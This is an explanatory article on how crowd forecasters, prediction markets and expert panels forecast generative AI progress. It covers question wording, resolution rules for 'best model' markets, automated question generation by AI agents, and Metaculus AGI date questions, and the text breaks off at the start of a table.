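# How crowd forecasters predict the course of generative AI

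## Crowd forecasting and the questions it asks about AI

Crowd forecasting is the practice of asking many people the same precisely worded question about the future, getting a probability from each, and combining the answers into a single forecast. Unlike an opinion poll, it checks the answers against events. Every question has a deadline and resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as each answer and which source to use. When the deadline or the event arrives, the organizers resolve the question by applying those rules, then score everyone. The method became well known through its use in geopolitics, and forecasters now use it widely on generative AI, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals that produce text, images and computer code.

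Forecasters are polled as a crowd because a combined forecast usually beats the large majority of the individual forecasts that go into it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence for this "wisdom of the crowd" from prediction markets and political forecasting, and notes that the effect in its textbook form needs independent and unbiased judgments. When some people guess too high and others too low, their errors cancel. But people who forecast AI tend to read the same company announcements, and if they all believe them, their errors don't cancel.

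One example is Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), which opened on 18 July 2025. The ARC Prize is a competition on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models) on which AI systems then did far worse than people. The question had seven possible answers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and "Another organization". Its source was the competition's own leaderboard, and ties went to the model with the lower cost per task, then to the answer higher on the list. By the time forecasting closed on 3 November, 23 people had entered 60 forecasts, each dividing 100% among the seven answers. The crowd then gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28%, Google 17%, and the other four 9% or less each. An organization outside the six named won, and the site resolved the question as "Another organization".

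The crowd gave the eventual answer a 28% chance, one percentage point less than its favorite. Outcomes with that probability happen often, so the favorite's loss doesn't make the forecast a failure. It isn't much of a success either, since a single resolved question provides very little evidence of a crowd's skill, which is why forecasters care about long records.

### Where people forecast, and what they get for it

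Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast without staking anything. The main reward is standing on the site. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site ranked people by points until late 2023 and now uses two scores, one measured against chance and one against other forecasters. Metaculus tournaments also pay cash. Each person's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total score against other forecasters, so someone with twice the score earns four times as much. For each question, the site shows a combined forecast called the community prediction.

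Good Judgment Open is also open to everyone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research project that ran for several years. It groups questions into themed "challenges", each with a leaderboard, and users can read and dispute one another's reasoning. The best of them may become superforecasters. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and the rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics, such as elections and ceasefires, so the title alone doesn't show whether a superforecaster's skill carries over to AI.

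In a prediction market, people bet on an event instead of stating its probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. She expects to make ten cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can likewise expect to profit by selling, which pushes it back down. Manifold argues in its user guide that the price converges over time on the market's best estimate of the probability.

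Manifold users bet with a play-money currency called mana. They start with a free balance and cannot exchange mana for cash. *Predicting the future with the power of the internet*, an explainer, points out that anyone can create a market on the site and write its resolution criteria. As a result, Manifold carries questions that no commercial exchange would bother to list.

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, describes Kalshi as a regulated exchange. One of Kalshi's AI contracts is on which company's model will lead the coding table of the benchmark LiveBench on the last day of 2026. In August 2026 traders were offering close to 60 cents for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), while a panel of eight, which the outlet describes as experts, gave Anthropic a median of 35.0%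 and OpenAI 36.7%. Market prices can be wrong even when traders bet real money, and different groups of forecasters can disagree widely on the same question.

By contrast, the organizers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) choose their crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 to collect forecasts from the people policymakers consult about AI. When Murphy and colleagues described the panel that November, it had 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on AI policy. The organizers found candidates through citation counts, top-rated conference papers, contributions to leading models and the staff pages of policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison. Surveys go out about once a month,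 and the tenth closed in July 2026. Part of the pay depends on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Murphy and colleagues count about 4,000 experts in their full sampling frame, of whom only 280 had completed a survey. The share was lowest in industry, at 57 of 1,640. They reweight the answers so that the respondents resemble the full frame, and report that this leaves the main results unchanged. But reweighting can only correct for recorded traits, so it will not remove the bias if people who find AI exciting are more willing to spend 44 minutes a month on the surveys.

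AI Digest's yearly survey asks for forecasts of the year ahead and recruits mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. The 2025 edition had 421 respondents, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze it. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and of those, 80% had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety and much less common elsewhere. The survey is therefore useful for testing whether that community's expectations prove accurate, but it is a poor guide to what experts in general think.

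Crowd forecasting about AI is recent. Researchers had surveyed AI scientists since at least 2014, but mostly in one-off studies that didn't pay for accuracy. Sets of AI questions appeared on Metaculus in 2019 and 2020, including two about the arrival of general AI that people were still answering in June 2026. In the summer and autumn of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated AI and other long-term dangers in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute later published early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The AI Digest survey for 2025 and LEAP followed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how prediction markets grew from a niche pastime into a business worth billions of dollars by the middle of 2026. By November, AI systems were forecasting as well as the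 best human forecasters.

### The forms a question can take

The simplest questions have a yes or no answer. For example, Metaculus users have been estimating the probability that a song created by AI will reach the Billboard Hot 100 before 2027. Each forecaster may enter any figure from 0.1% to 99.9%, and in June 2026 the community prediction was 61.6%.

Multiple-choice questions, like the one about the ARC Prize, offer a list of answers whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Markets handle such questions by selling a separate contract on each answer. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%.

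When the answer is a number, such as the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined ranking of models) on 31 August 2026, Metaculus has forecasters draw a curve over the possible values instead of giving a single percentage. They use a slider to make the curve high where they think the answer probably lies and low where they think it unlikely. They can combine several curves if they see more than one likely outcome, for instance one in which a new model comes out in time and another in which it is delayed.

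Markets usually divide a number into ranges and treat each range as a possible answer. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had seven ranges, from under $1.25 trillion to over $2.5 trillion. The range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion led with 65.5%, but nobody could trade at that price. Betting for the range cost 68.3 cents, and betting against it cost 37.3 cents, which is the same as selling at 62.7 cents. The 65.5% was the midpoint between 68.3 and 62.7. The gap between those prices can be wide in a market with few traders, and the percentage alone doesn't show it.

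Date questions work like number questions, except that the answer is a date. The best known are about when someone will announce a general AI system. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" system was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032.

A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts the ordinary question of whether a party will win the next election with the conditional question of how a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. LEAP's tenth survey consisted largely of conditional questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert puts US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and at 85 if it is slow. At most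 one of those conditions will come true, so no outcome can test both figures. The ten-year gap may also reflect more than the effect of AI, because a forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine a richer and better governed world.

### Medians, quartiles and what they hide

A probability distribution spreads 100% over all the values a quantity might take. One example comes from Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small market that borrows its question from LEAP. Traders put 14% on a share below 5%, 38% on 5% to 10%, 21% on 10% to 15%, 11% on 15% to 20%, and the rest on higher shares.

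The median is the point where the probabilities, added from the lowest range up, reach 50%. The first range holds 14% and the second brings the total to 52%, so the median is just under a 10% share. Traders think the true figure is as likely to be above that point as below it. The quartiles, found the same way, are shares of roughly 6% and 16%, so traders see about an even chance that the answer will fall between the two. LEAP's experts had given a median of 8% for the same year.

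LEAP panelists give these points directly. For the share of work hours in 2030, the median expert's middle estimate was 18%. Panelists also gave a 25th percentile, the value they thought the true share had a one-in-four chance of falling below. The median answer was 9%, more than twice the 4.1% that Murphy and colleagues take as the level in late 2024.

Readers of such surveys often confuse a forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement among forecasters. When a chart of LEAP results shows a band between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the band usually describes the spread of the experts' middle estimates. For example, the experts in the top quarter expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while those in the bottom quarter expect less than a tenth. The band leaves out how unsure each expert was. Across the questions where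 the panel could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% to disagreement among forecasters. A chart that shows only the disagreement therefore makes the future look much more certain than the panel believes it is.

### What the questions are about

Most AI questions fall under a few subjects. The examples below are from 2025 and 2026, and the Metaculus figures are from June 2026.

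| Subject | Example | Forecast | Size of crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | median 88% | 421 took the survey |
| Releases and rankings | Company with the best model at the end of October 2026 (Polymarket) | Google, 70% | open market |
| Company revenue | Annualized revenue of the top two AI labs above $1 trillion in 2030 (Metaculus) | 70% | 9 |
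| Adoption and jobs | Employment in US finance and professional services down more than 1% in any one month before 2030 (Metaculus) | 6% | 11 |
| Law | A US law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030 (Metaculus) | 85% | 59 |
| Incidents | AI failure as the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs (Metaculus) | 25% | 468 |
| General AI | Date of the first general AI system (Metaculus) | February 2033 | about 1,900 |

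Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Like most of the quantities in the table, it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about more. It stands in for how much use the world is getting out of AI, as test scores stand in for ability.

LEAP covers several of these subjects by giving each survey a theme. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey about research, company valuations and hiring. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on another, about catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The eighth survey returned to general AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes it as the first to repeat an earlier question, which showed how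 the same panel had changed its mind.

Forecasters' attention is spread very unevenly across questions. On Metaculus, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, while only nine had forecast the trillion-dollar revenue question, which will be much easier to settle. The larger group is not necessarily more accurate, but the site displays both results in the same way, and a reader who sees "70%" in a news story cannot tell that it came from only a few people.

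## Writing a question that can be settled

Organizers can score a forecast only if they can later determine what happened, which is often hard with AI. People disagree about what "widely used" or "best model" means, so the question writer has to replace such terms with something a stranger could look up. Depending on the replacements chosen, two carefully worded questions about the same trend can end with opposite answers.

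The writer first names the uncertainty, chooses a proxy for it, and fixes the source, date and time. The writer then says what happens if there is a tie or the source disappears, and tests the text against unusual cases. "Will AI be widely used at work by the end of 2027?" is a good exercise because many people want to know the answer and nobody could settle the question as written.

### A worked example: AI at work

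To name the uncertainty, the writer has to find out how the forecast will be used. A software company wants to know how many firms will pay for AI. An economist may care more about how much of the country's work AI speeds up. Suppose the forecast is for a US college deciding whether to teach every student to work with AI. The college needs to know whether AI will be part of an ordinary working day for employees in general, including those outside the technology industry.

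Nobody counts ordinary working days that involve AI, so the college needs a proxy. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, recommend using one specific indicator as a proxy for a broad event. In their example, the firing of more than ten missiles within 24 hours stands in for a war between China and Taiwan. The question writer still has to define "missile", but that is much easier than defining "war".

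Several measures could settle whether AI is "widely" used at work. Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Fortune (December 2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI. If "widely" means "by more than half", the answer by Gallup's looser measure was already yes before forecasting began. For the answer to become yes by the other two measures in little more than a year, daily use would have to triple and use by businesses would have to double.

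These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. Each business counts once, whether it employs five people or fifty thousand, and employees can use AI tools that their employer never bought. LEAP's experts forecast yet another measure, the share of work hours. For the college, daily use is the most relevant measure.

Bosse and colleagues advise setting the threshold where the answer is most uncertain, so that a reasonable forecaster would ideally give a probability between 30% and 70%. A threshold of 50% for daily use would attract forecasts near zero, and 17% is probably too easy to reach. At 20%, either answer is plausible, but that isn't what anyone means by "widely", so the organizers have to remove the word from the question's title. They can also avoid choosing a threshold by asking people to forecast the percentage itself.

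The data may also come out after the question's deadline. Gallup published its figure for the third quarter of 2026 in November, so the figure for the last quarter of 2027 will probably not be out by 31 December 2027. The question writer can use the third-quarter figure or wait until 2028 for the fourth-quarter one. Either is better than relying on a report that may never appear. Bosse and colleagues warn against asking whether global AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Those firms might not publish that number, and if they did, it would probably come after the deadline.

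Finally, the writer invents awkward outcomes and checks whether the text covers them. Gallup might print 20% when the true share is 19.6%. It might skip a quarter, split "daily" into "once a day" and "several times a day", or correct a figure months later. A finished question could read as follows:

> *Will at least 20% of US employees use AI at work daily in the fourth quarter of 2027, by Gallup's count?* Gallup's figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 16%. The question resolves Yes if Gallup's figure for the fourth quarter of 2027 is 20% or higher, and No if it is lower. The figure is the share of all US employees who use AI at work daily or more often, as first published on Gallup's website with Gallup's rounding. Later corrections don't count. If Gallup splits daily use into several answers, they are added together. Forecasting closes at 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, or when Gallup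 publishes the figure, if that is earlier. If Gallup has published no figure for the fourth quarter by 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2028, the question resolves on its figure for the third quarter of 2027. If Gallup has published neither by then, the question is annulled.

A stranger could settle this in ten minutes, but the answer can still miss what the college wanted to know. If a firm has 100 employees, 16 of whom use AI daily, and lays off ten of the others, the share using AI daily rises from 16% to 17.8% even though nobody has started using AI. If the firm instead hands its customer service to AI systems that run unattended, AI does more of the firm's work, but the share of employees using it need not rise.

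### "Best AI model", clause by clause

Polymarket runs monthly markets where traders bet money on which AI model is best. It warns traders that a market's title only describes the question and that the rules determine how it resolves. The "best model" markets resolve according to the leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), where members of the public compare models' answers and vote for the ones they prefer.

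The wording changed several times in 2026. Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* reproduces an early version. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* reproduces a later one, from a market with 7,380 traders. In Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, traders bet on individual models instead of companies. Kalshi sets out its own terms for the same leaderboard in *TOPMODEL*.

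| | Polymarket, January | Polymarket, June | Polymarket, August | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | company | company | model | model |
| Time of check (US Eastern) | noon | noon | noon | 10 a.m. |
| Style control | on | off | off | not specified |
| Order | score | rank, then unrounded score | rank, then unrounded score | rank, then score |
| Last tie-break | alphabet | alphabet | alphabet | most votes, then earlier release |
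| If the source disappears for good | another source | another source | "Other" wins | Kalshi determines payouts |

Naming a single source prevents arguments about what "best" means, but it also narrows "best" to "preferred by Arena's voters". *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) notes that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not a test of absolute ability. News reports often drop that qualification. When Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance in October 2026, 吳 presented the odds as the market's judgment of the companies' strength in AI development. Yet two months earlier, according to 商傳媒, OpenAI held four of the top six places for coding on LiveBench, which doesn't rank models by votes. Even the commentary on Polymarket's August page attributed the leading model's odds to its results on coding and office-work benchmarks, which don't count toward Arena's ranking.

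The noon check uses the table at a single moment, so a bet on a model that leads for 29 days and falls behind on the thirtieth loses. A bet on a model that takes first place at 11 a.m. wins on Polymarket and loses on Kalshi. Kalshi's earlier contracts required a company only to hold first place on any day before the deadline, so a short lead counted as much as a long one. A single check also makes advance knowledge of the table valuable. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, a contract on the same leaderboard, therefore bars trading by the source's employees and anyone else with important unpublished information about the ranking. The ban makes the market fairer to other traders, but it also excludes the people best able to correct a wrong price.

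Voters on Arena tend to favor long, neatly formatted answers. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates this effect and subtracts it from the scores, so the ranking more closely reflects content. The rankings with style control on and off can have different winners, and in June Polymarket ran a market on each. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* used the ranking with it off. Arena's page opens with style control on, so a trader in an "off" market has to change the setting to see the ranking that will decide her bet. Robinhood reminds its customers to do this.

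The June and August rules put Arena's rank ahead of its score, but this hardly affects who wins. In the older column, named "Rank (UB)" in Kalshi's terms, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margins of error. IT之家 gives early September scores of 1507 ± 5 for claude-fable-5 and 1505 ± 4 for claude-opus-4-6-high. The first score could lie between 1502 and 1512 and the second between 1501 and 1509. These ranges overlap, so both models would rank first. No model can be better than the top scorer by more than the margins of error, so the top scorer always ranks first and then wins any tie on score. The top scorer also wins if Arena ranks models by score alone. Rank matters only in markets that pay everyone who shares first place, where overlapping margins can produce several winners.

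The more important change was to the tie-break. Under the January rules, companies with equal scores were ranked alphabetically, whereas the June rules first compare the unrounded scores behind the table. Such ties are plausible, since two versions of Claude Opus were level at 1552 on Arena's coding table in early September. Alphabetical order settles ties immediately and without dispute, but it gives Anthropic a small permanent advantage over Google, and Google one over xAI. Kalshi's tie-breaks favor older models instead. Claude-opus-4-6-high had 72,099 votes, against 27,189 for claude-fable-5, mostly because it is older and has had more time to collect them.

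Rules also have to cover winners that nobody listed. In January, Polymarket reserved a dozen places, with names such as "Company A", that it could give to newcomers, and added an "Other". The August market had three named models and an "Other" for everything else, with no additions after opening. An unlisted model, claude-fable-5, led Arena's overall table in the week that began on 31 August. If it also led at noon on 31 August with style control off, "Other" won and the market did not identify the best model. Kalshi's LiveBench contracts have no "Other", so all nine pay nothing if an unlisted company comes first. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth in August, and the panel described by 商傳媒 put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%.

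The clauses differ most on what happens if the resolution source is lost. A clause that allows "another resolution source" keeps the market open, but someone has to choose the replacement, perhaps after it is clear who would profit. Resolving the market to "Other" removes that discretion but pays people because a website closed. In Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the answer becomes No. Each of these adds a little probability to one answer for reasons unrelated to AI. The risk is small for a busy leaderboard, though leaderboards do change. Between the June and August markets, the address in the rules changed from lmarena.ai to arena.ai, and Polymarket added a clause to exclude entries marked "AutoEval".

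On Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer to a question by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong. Others then have two hours to dispute it. A dispute leads to a second proposal, and if that is also disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Questions that go to a vote take four to six days to settle. Polymarket can also publish clarifications after trading has begun, as long as they don't change the question's fundamental intent.

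### How questions fail

A voting procedure can't fix ambiguous wording. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market that required a "permanent" peace deal. An interim agreement came instead, and in June 2026 traders were still disputing whether it counted. AI questions are often ambiguous too. The best-known example is the term "general AI". A smaller one is a question about a program that plays a video game with "no hardcoded knowledge". Programmers could disagree for weeks about whether that allows the program to start with the rules of the game.

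A clearly worded question can also fail to cover a situation that later arises. Suppose the criteria for "Will speech recognition software beat people?" require a journal article that finds the software makes fewer errors. An article then finds that the software makes fewer errors than people on recorded business meetings but more on most other kinds of speech. The question is underspecified because its writer didn't consider a split result, so the organizers have to guess what was meant or annul the question.

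Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Organizers annulled one question about an AI system placing an order at Starbucks. Even for a coffee order, the criteria have to establish whether a person may approve the payment, whether the chain's own app counts as the AI, and what evidence would be enough if only the customer saw it happen.

Even a well-worded question can be impossible to settle if its data source fails. A US government shutdown stopped the data collection that one of Bosse and colleagues' questions relied on. The same could happen to a question that relies on the Census Bureau's figures for AI use.

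A company can also stop issuing the rating that a question depends on. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked for the highest risk level that OpenAI would report for its models' powers of persuasion, one of four dangers that the company then rated from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, so the question lapsed and forecasters who had judged the models well got no credit. Companies can change their ratings whenever they like, which makes the ratings risky proxies even though they seem official and are easy to look up.

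Annulling questions can bias the results that remain, because forecasters predict only what will happen if a question isn't annulled. For example, if companies were more likely to drop a risk category when their models were about to reach its top level, the remaining questions would make the models look safer than they were.

Some questions resolve on a technicality, which is usually called spurious resolution. For example, the US government might take over a failing carmaker to save its factories. If the carmaker has a research group for self-driving cars, the literal answer to "Will the US government nationalize an AI lab?" is yes, although this isn't the kind of event people had in mind. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI Model*, a market on the Arena score of xAI's next release, guard against one form of spurious resolution. A model name that appears on the company's website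 by mistake or as placeholder text does not count as a release unless the public can use the model.

That market is still open to another fault, the trivial pathway, in which the answer depends mainly on something dull. The answer is No if Arena shows no score for the new model by the end of the seventh day after its release, so traders must estimate how quickly Arena lists new models as well as how good the model will be. The fault is worse in questions about neglected benchmarks. A forecast of when AI will beat people at the game Angry Birds depends mostly on whether a well-funded lab will take an interest, because hardly anyone enters the yearly contest and scores have been falling.

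A badly chosen number can spoil a well-worded question. "When will AI be able to do 100% of jobs?" may have a much later answer than the same question with 99.999%, because of a few unusual occupations that the question wasn't meant to be about. Asking whether AI research will cost less than $100 trillion in a year is uninformative, because that is roughly the output of the whole world economy. A badly chosen deadline can also make a question uninformative. Bosse and colleagues found that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no.

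The last fault is that some questions reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2030. If that happens, nobody will be left to score her forecast. She can only be scored if the answer is No, so she does best by entering the lowest probability the site allows. Rewording the question won't help, because nobody can ever be rewarded for predicting Yes.

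### Exact criteria and what people want to know

Most of these repairs make a question more exact, and exactness pulls it away from what people care about. A little arithmetic shows how far. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that Google will have the most capable model at the end of the month. If it does, she expects it to lead on Arena 70% of the time. If it doesn't, she still expects it to lead 40% of the time, since voters like its style. The chance that Google leads on Arena is then

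0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.52.

The trader should pay up to 52 cents for the contract even though she thinks there is only a 40% chance that Google has the best model. A newspaper that reports the price as the odds that Google has the best model will be 12 points too high, even if she has made no mistake. If Google does lead the leaderboard, she should raise her estimate only to 54%, which is the 28% chance that Google both leads and has the best model, divided by the 52% chance that it leads. A good proxy almost always happens when the real event does and almost never otherwise, and few AI leaderboards come close to that.

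Leaderboards are also imperfect proxies because a model's rank depends partly on luck, which can decide the order when the leading scores differ by less than their margins of error. A company that enters many versions of a model also has more chances to come first. In early September 2026, Anthropic held the top three places on Arena's overall table with three models that were three points apart.

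One remedy is to let people judge the outcome. A question from several years ago was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of school mathematics problems. It would resolve Yes if there was a credible report of that score, if a council of experts judged it 95% likely that a competent lab could reach the score if it tried, or if the council accepted an equally impressive result on another test. The last two conditions deal with the trivial pathway, since a lab no longer has to run that exact test. But forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion as well as the progress of AI, which is the difficulty with all panel-vote questions.

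Asking several narrow questions often works better. The college could ask for forecasts of Gallup's daily figure, the Census figure and the share of work hours, each with plain criteria. If all three point the same way, the college can be fairly confident about AI at work. If they diverge, they may reveal something a single question would have hidden, such as firms buying AI that their staff rarely use. But each question needs its own crowd, and many AI questions already attract only a handful of forecasters.

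### Letting AI write and settle the questions

Writing questions this carefully takes time, so Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system to automate it. In autumn 2025 they gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, to start from. The agents searched the web and suggested 14,073 rough questions, and other agents rewrote each one with definitions, a time zone, a start date and a source. More agents then graded the rewritten questions, and the system kept only those with the top grade for quality, for clarity and for the likelihood that an AI agent could settle them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the rough ones.

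All the questions had deadlines by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up every answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 handled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An experienced forecaster settled a random 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each.

The forecaster found that three of the 100 should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimated the rate for the whole set by starting from the assumption that every rate was equally likely, which gives (3 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 3.9%. They compare this with the 8% on Metaculus and conclude that the system matches or exceeds human quality. The evidence for "exceeds" is weak, because the 95% interval around their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also ran for less than three months, which gave sources little time to disappear. When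 outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

The system settled questions well but annulled too few. Of the 100 answers checked by hand, four were wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%. Two of the four were questions that the agents should have annulled. Across the full set, the agents annulled five questions, or 0.3%, but the hand-checked sample suggests they should have annulled about ten times as many. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. They tended to rely on the snippets in Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

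They also had difficulty establishing that something had not happened. A lack of news is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, because everyone would hear about an attack, but it is weak evidence that the US Treasury has not added five names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong because they found no news of any additions.

Bosse and colleagues also had AI models of different strength forecast the questions, to test whether more skilled forecasters would score better. Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better) of 0.134, against 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the questions had been trivial or hopelessly vague, the stronger model would have had little advantage.

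The study sorted its questions into twelve subjects, none of them AI, and lists AI development among the areas to try next. Questions about AI may prove harder than those about diplomacy or hurricanes, because the agents had trouble with web pages that show their data only after a click, and changing Arena's style control setting requires one. An agent that can't change it could settle a market from the wrong table without noticing. The models in the study are now about a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

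## Asking when general AI will arrive

The most quoted AI forecasts are dates for the arrival of general AI, a system that could do most kinds of mental work instead of one or two. It is often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence. There is no agreed test for it, so question writers have defined its arrival either by a checklist of feats or by a panel vote, in which forecasters predict what a named group of people will say at a later date. In spring 2026, Metaculus' main checklist question had a median in the early 2030s, while experts answering a panel-vote question gave a median of 2050.

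### Two checklists on Metaculus

Anthony (2020) listed four feats for a "weakly general" system in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Later that year, Barnett (2020) set a harder list in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Kind of feat | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
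| Language and knowledge | Get 90% of a robust set of Winograd schemas right | Average 90%, with at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam-style questions |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

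In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. In the adversarial kind, the judges are told to ask hard questions that favor the human. Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. Both lists require one system, rather than a bundle of specialized programs, to do everything. The system must be integrated enough to explain its answers or describe what it sees as it works.

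AI models appear to have met most of the requirements on the weaker list. According to Blockchain News (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left, and that models as old as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had met the other requirements. A strict reader could dispute two of those. The Loebner contest has ended, so somebody has to judge whether a newer Turing test is of the same type. The SAT item requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Models trained on much of the public web have probably seen more than that, and companies rarely publish what they train on.

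In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground maze of keys and traps. Programs that learn by trying to score points used to fail at it because the points are so far apart. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a 2025 trial of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser by looking at the screen. The tester concluded that Operator met the criterion in spirit, though it struggled with the exact task because of its poor vision. That year, 61 people answered a related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allowed less than 30 minutes of learning. Their median forecast was 29 January 2026. Two weeks after that date, Mollick still considered the game criterion unmet.

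By late 2026 the obstacle was more likely a lack of testing than a lack of ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could reuse its earlier reasoning. This is good evidence but not proof, because the Atari game, unlike these games, doesn't wait for the player to move. The criterion also requires a system to "learn" the game, which is an awkward word for a language model that has probably already read several guides to it.

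AI systems have more left to do on the stricter list. Leading models now do very well on tests like its exam questions and programming problems, though companies tend to report an average rather than the lowest subject score. But someone has to organize judges for the long Turing test and provide robot hands for the model car task. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market with criteria copied from Barnett's, can resolve in three ways: a demonstration of all four feats, a confident and credible statement from a developer that its system could manage them, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts of his choice. The stricter question was still open on Metaculus on 6 December 2026, so apparently no developer had made a statement that satisfied the site. The weaker question was also open when Metaculus showed a forecast for it in the second half of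 the year.

### A date that kept its distance

In early 2020, when about 20 people had answered the weaker question, the median forecast was 2050. By 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, it had moved to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Most of the change came in a single year. The median for the stricter question moved just as abruptly, from mid-2057 to October 2031. The weaker question was still open after January 2026.

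The later medians are below. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that stores dated copies of web pages, preserved the ones for March 2026.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Months ahead | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 22–24 | |
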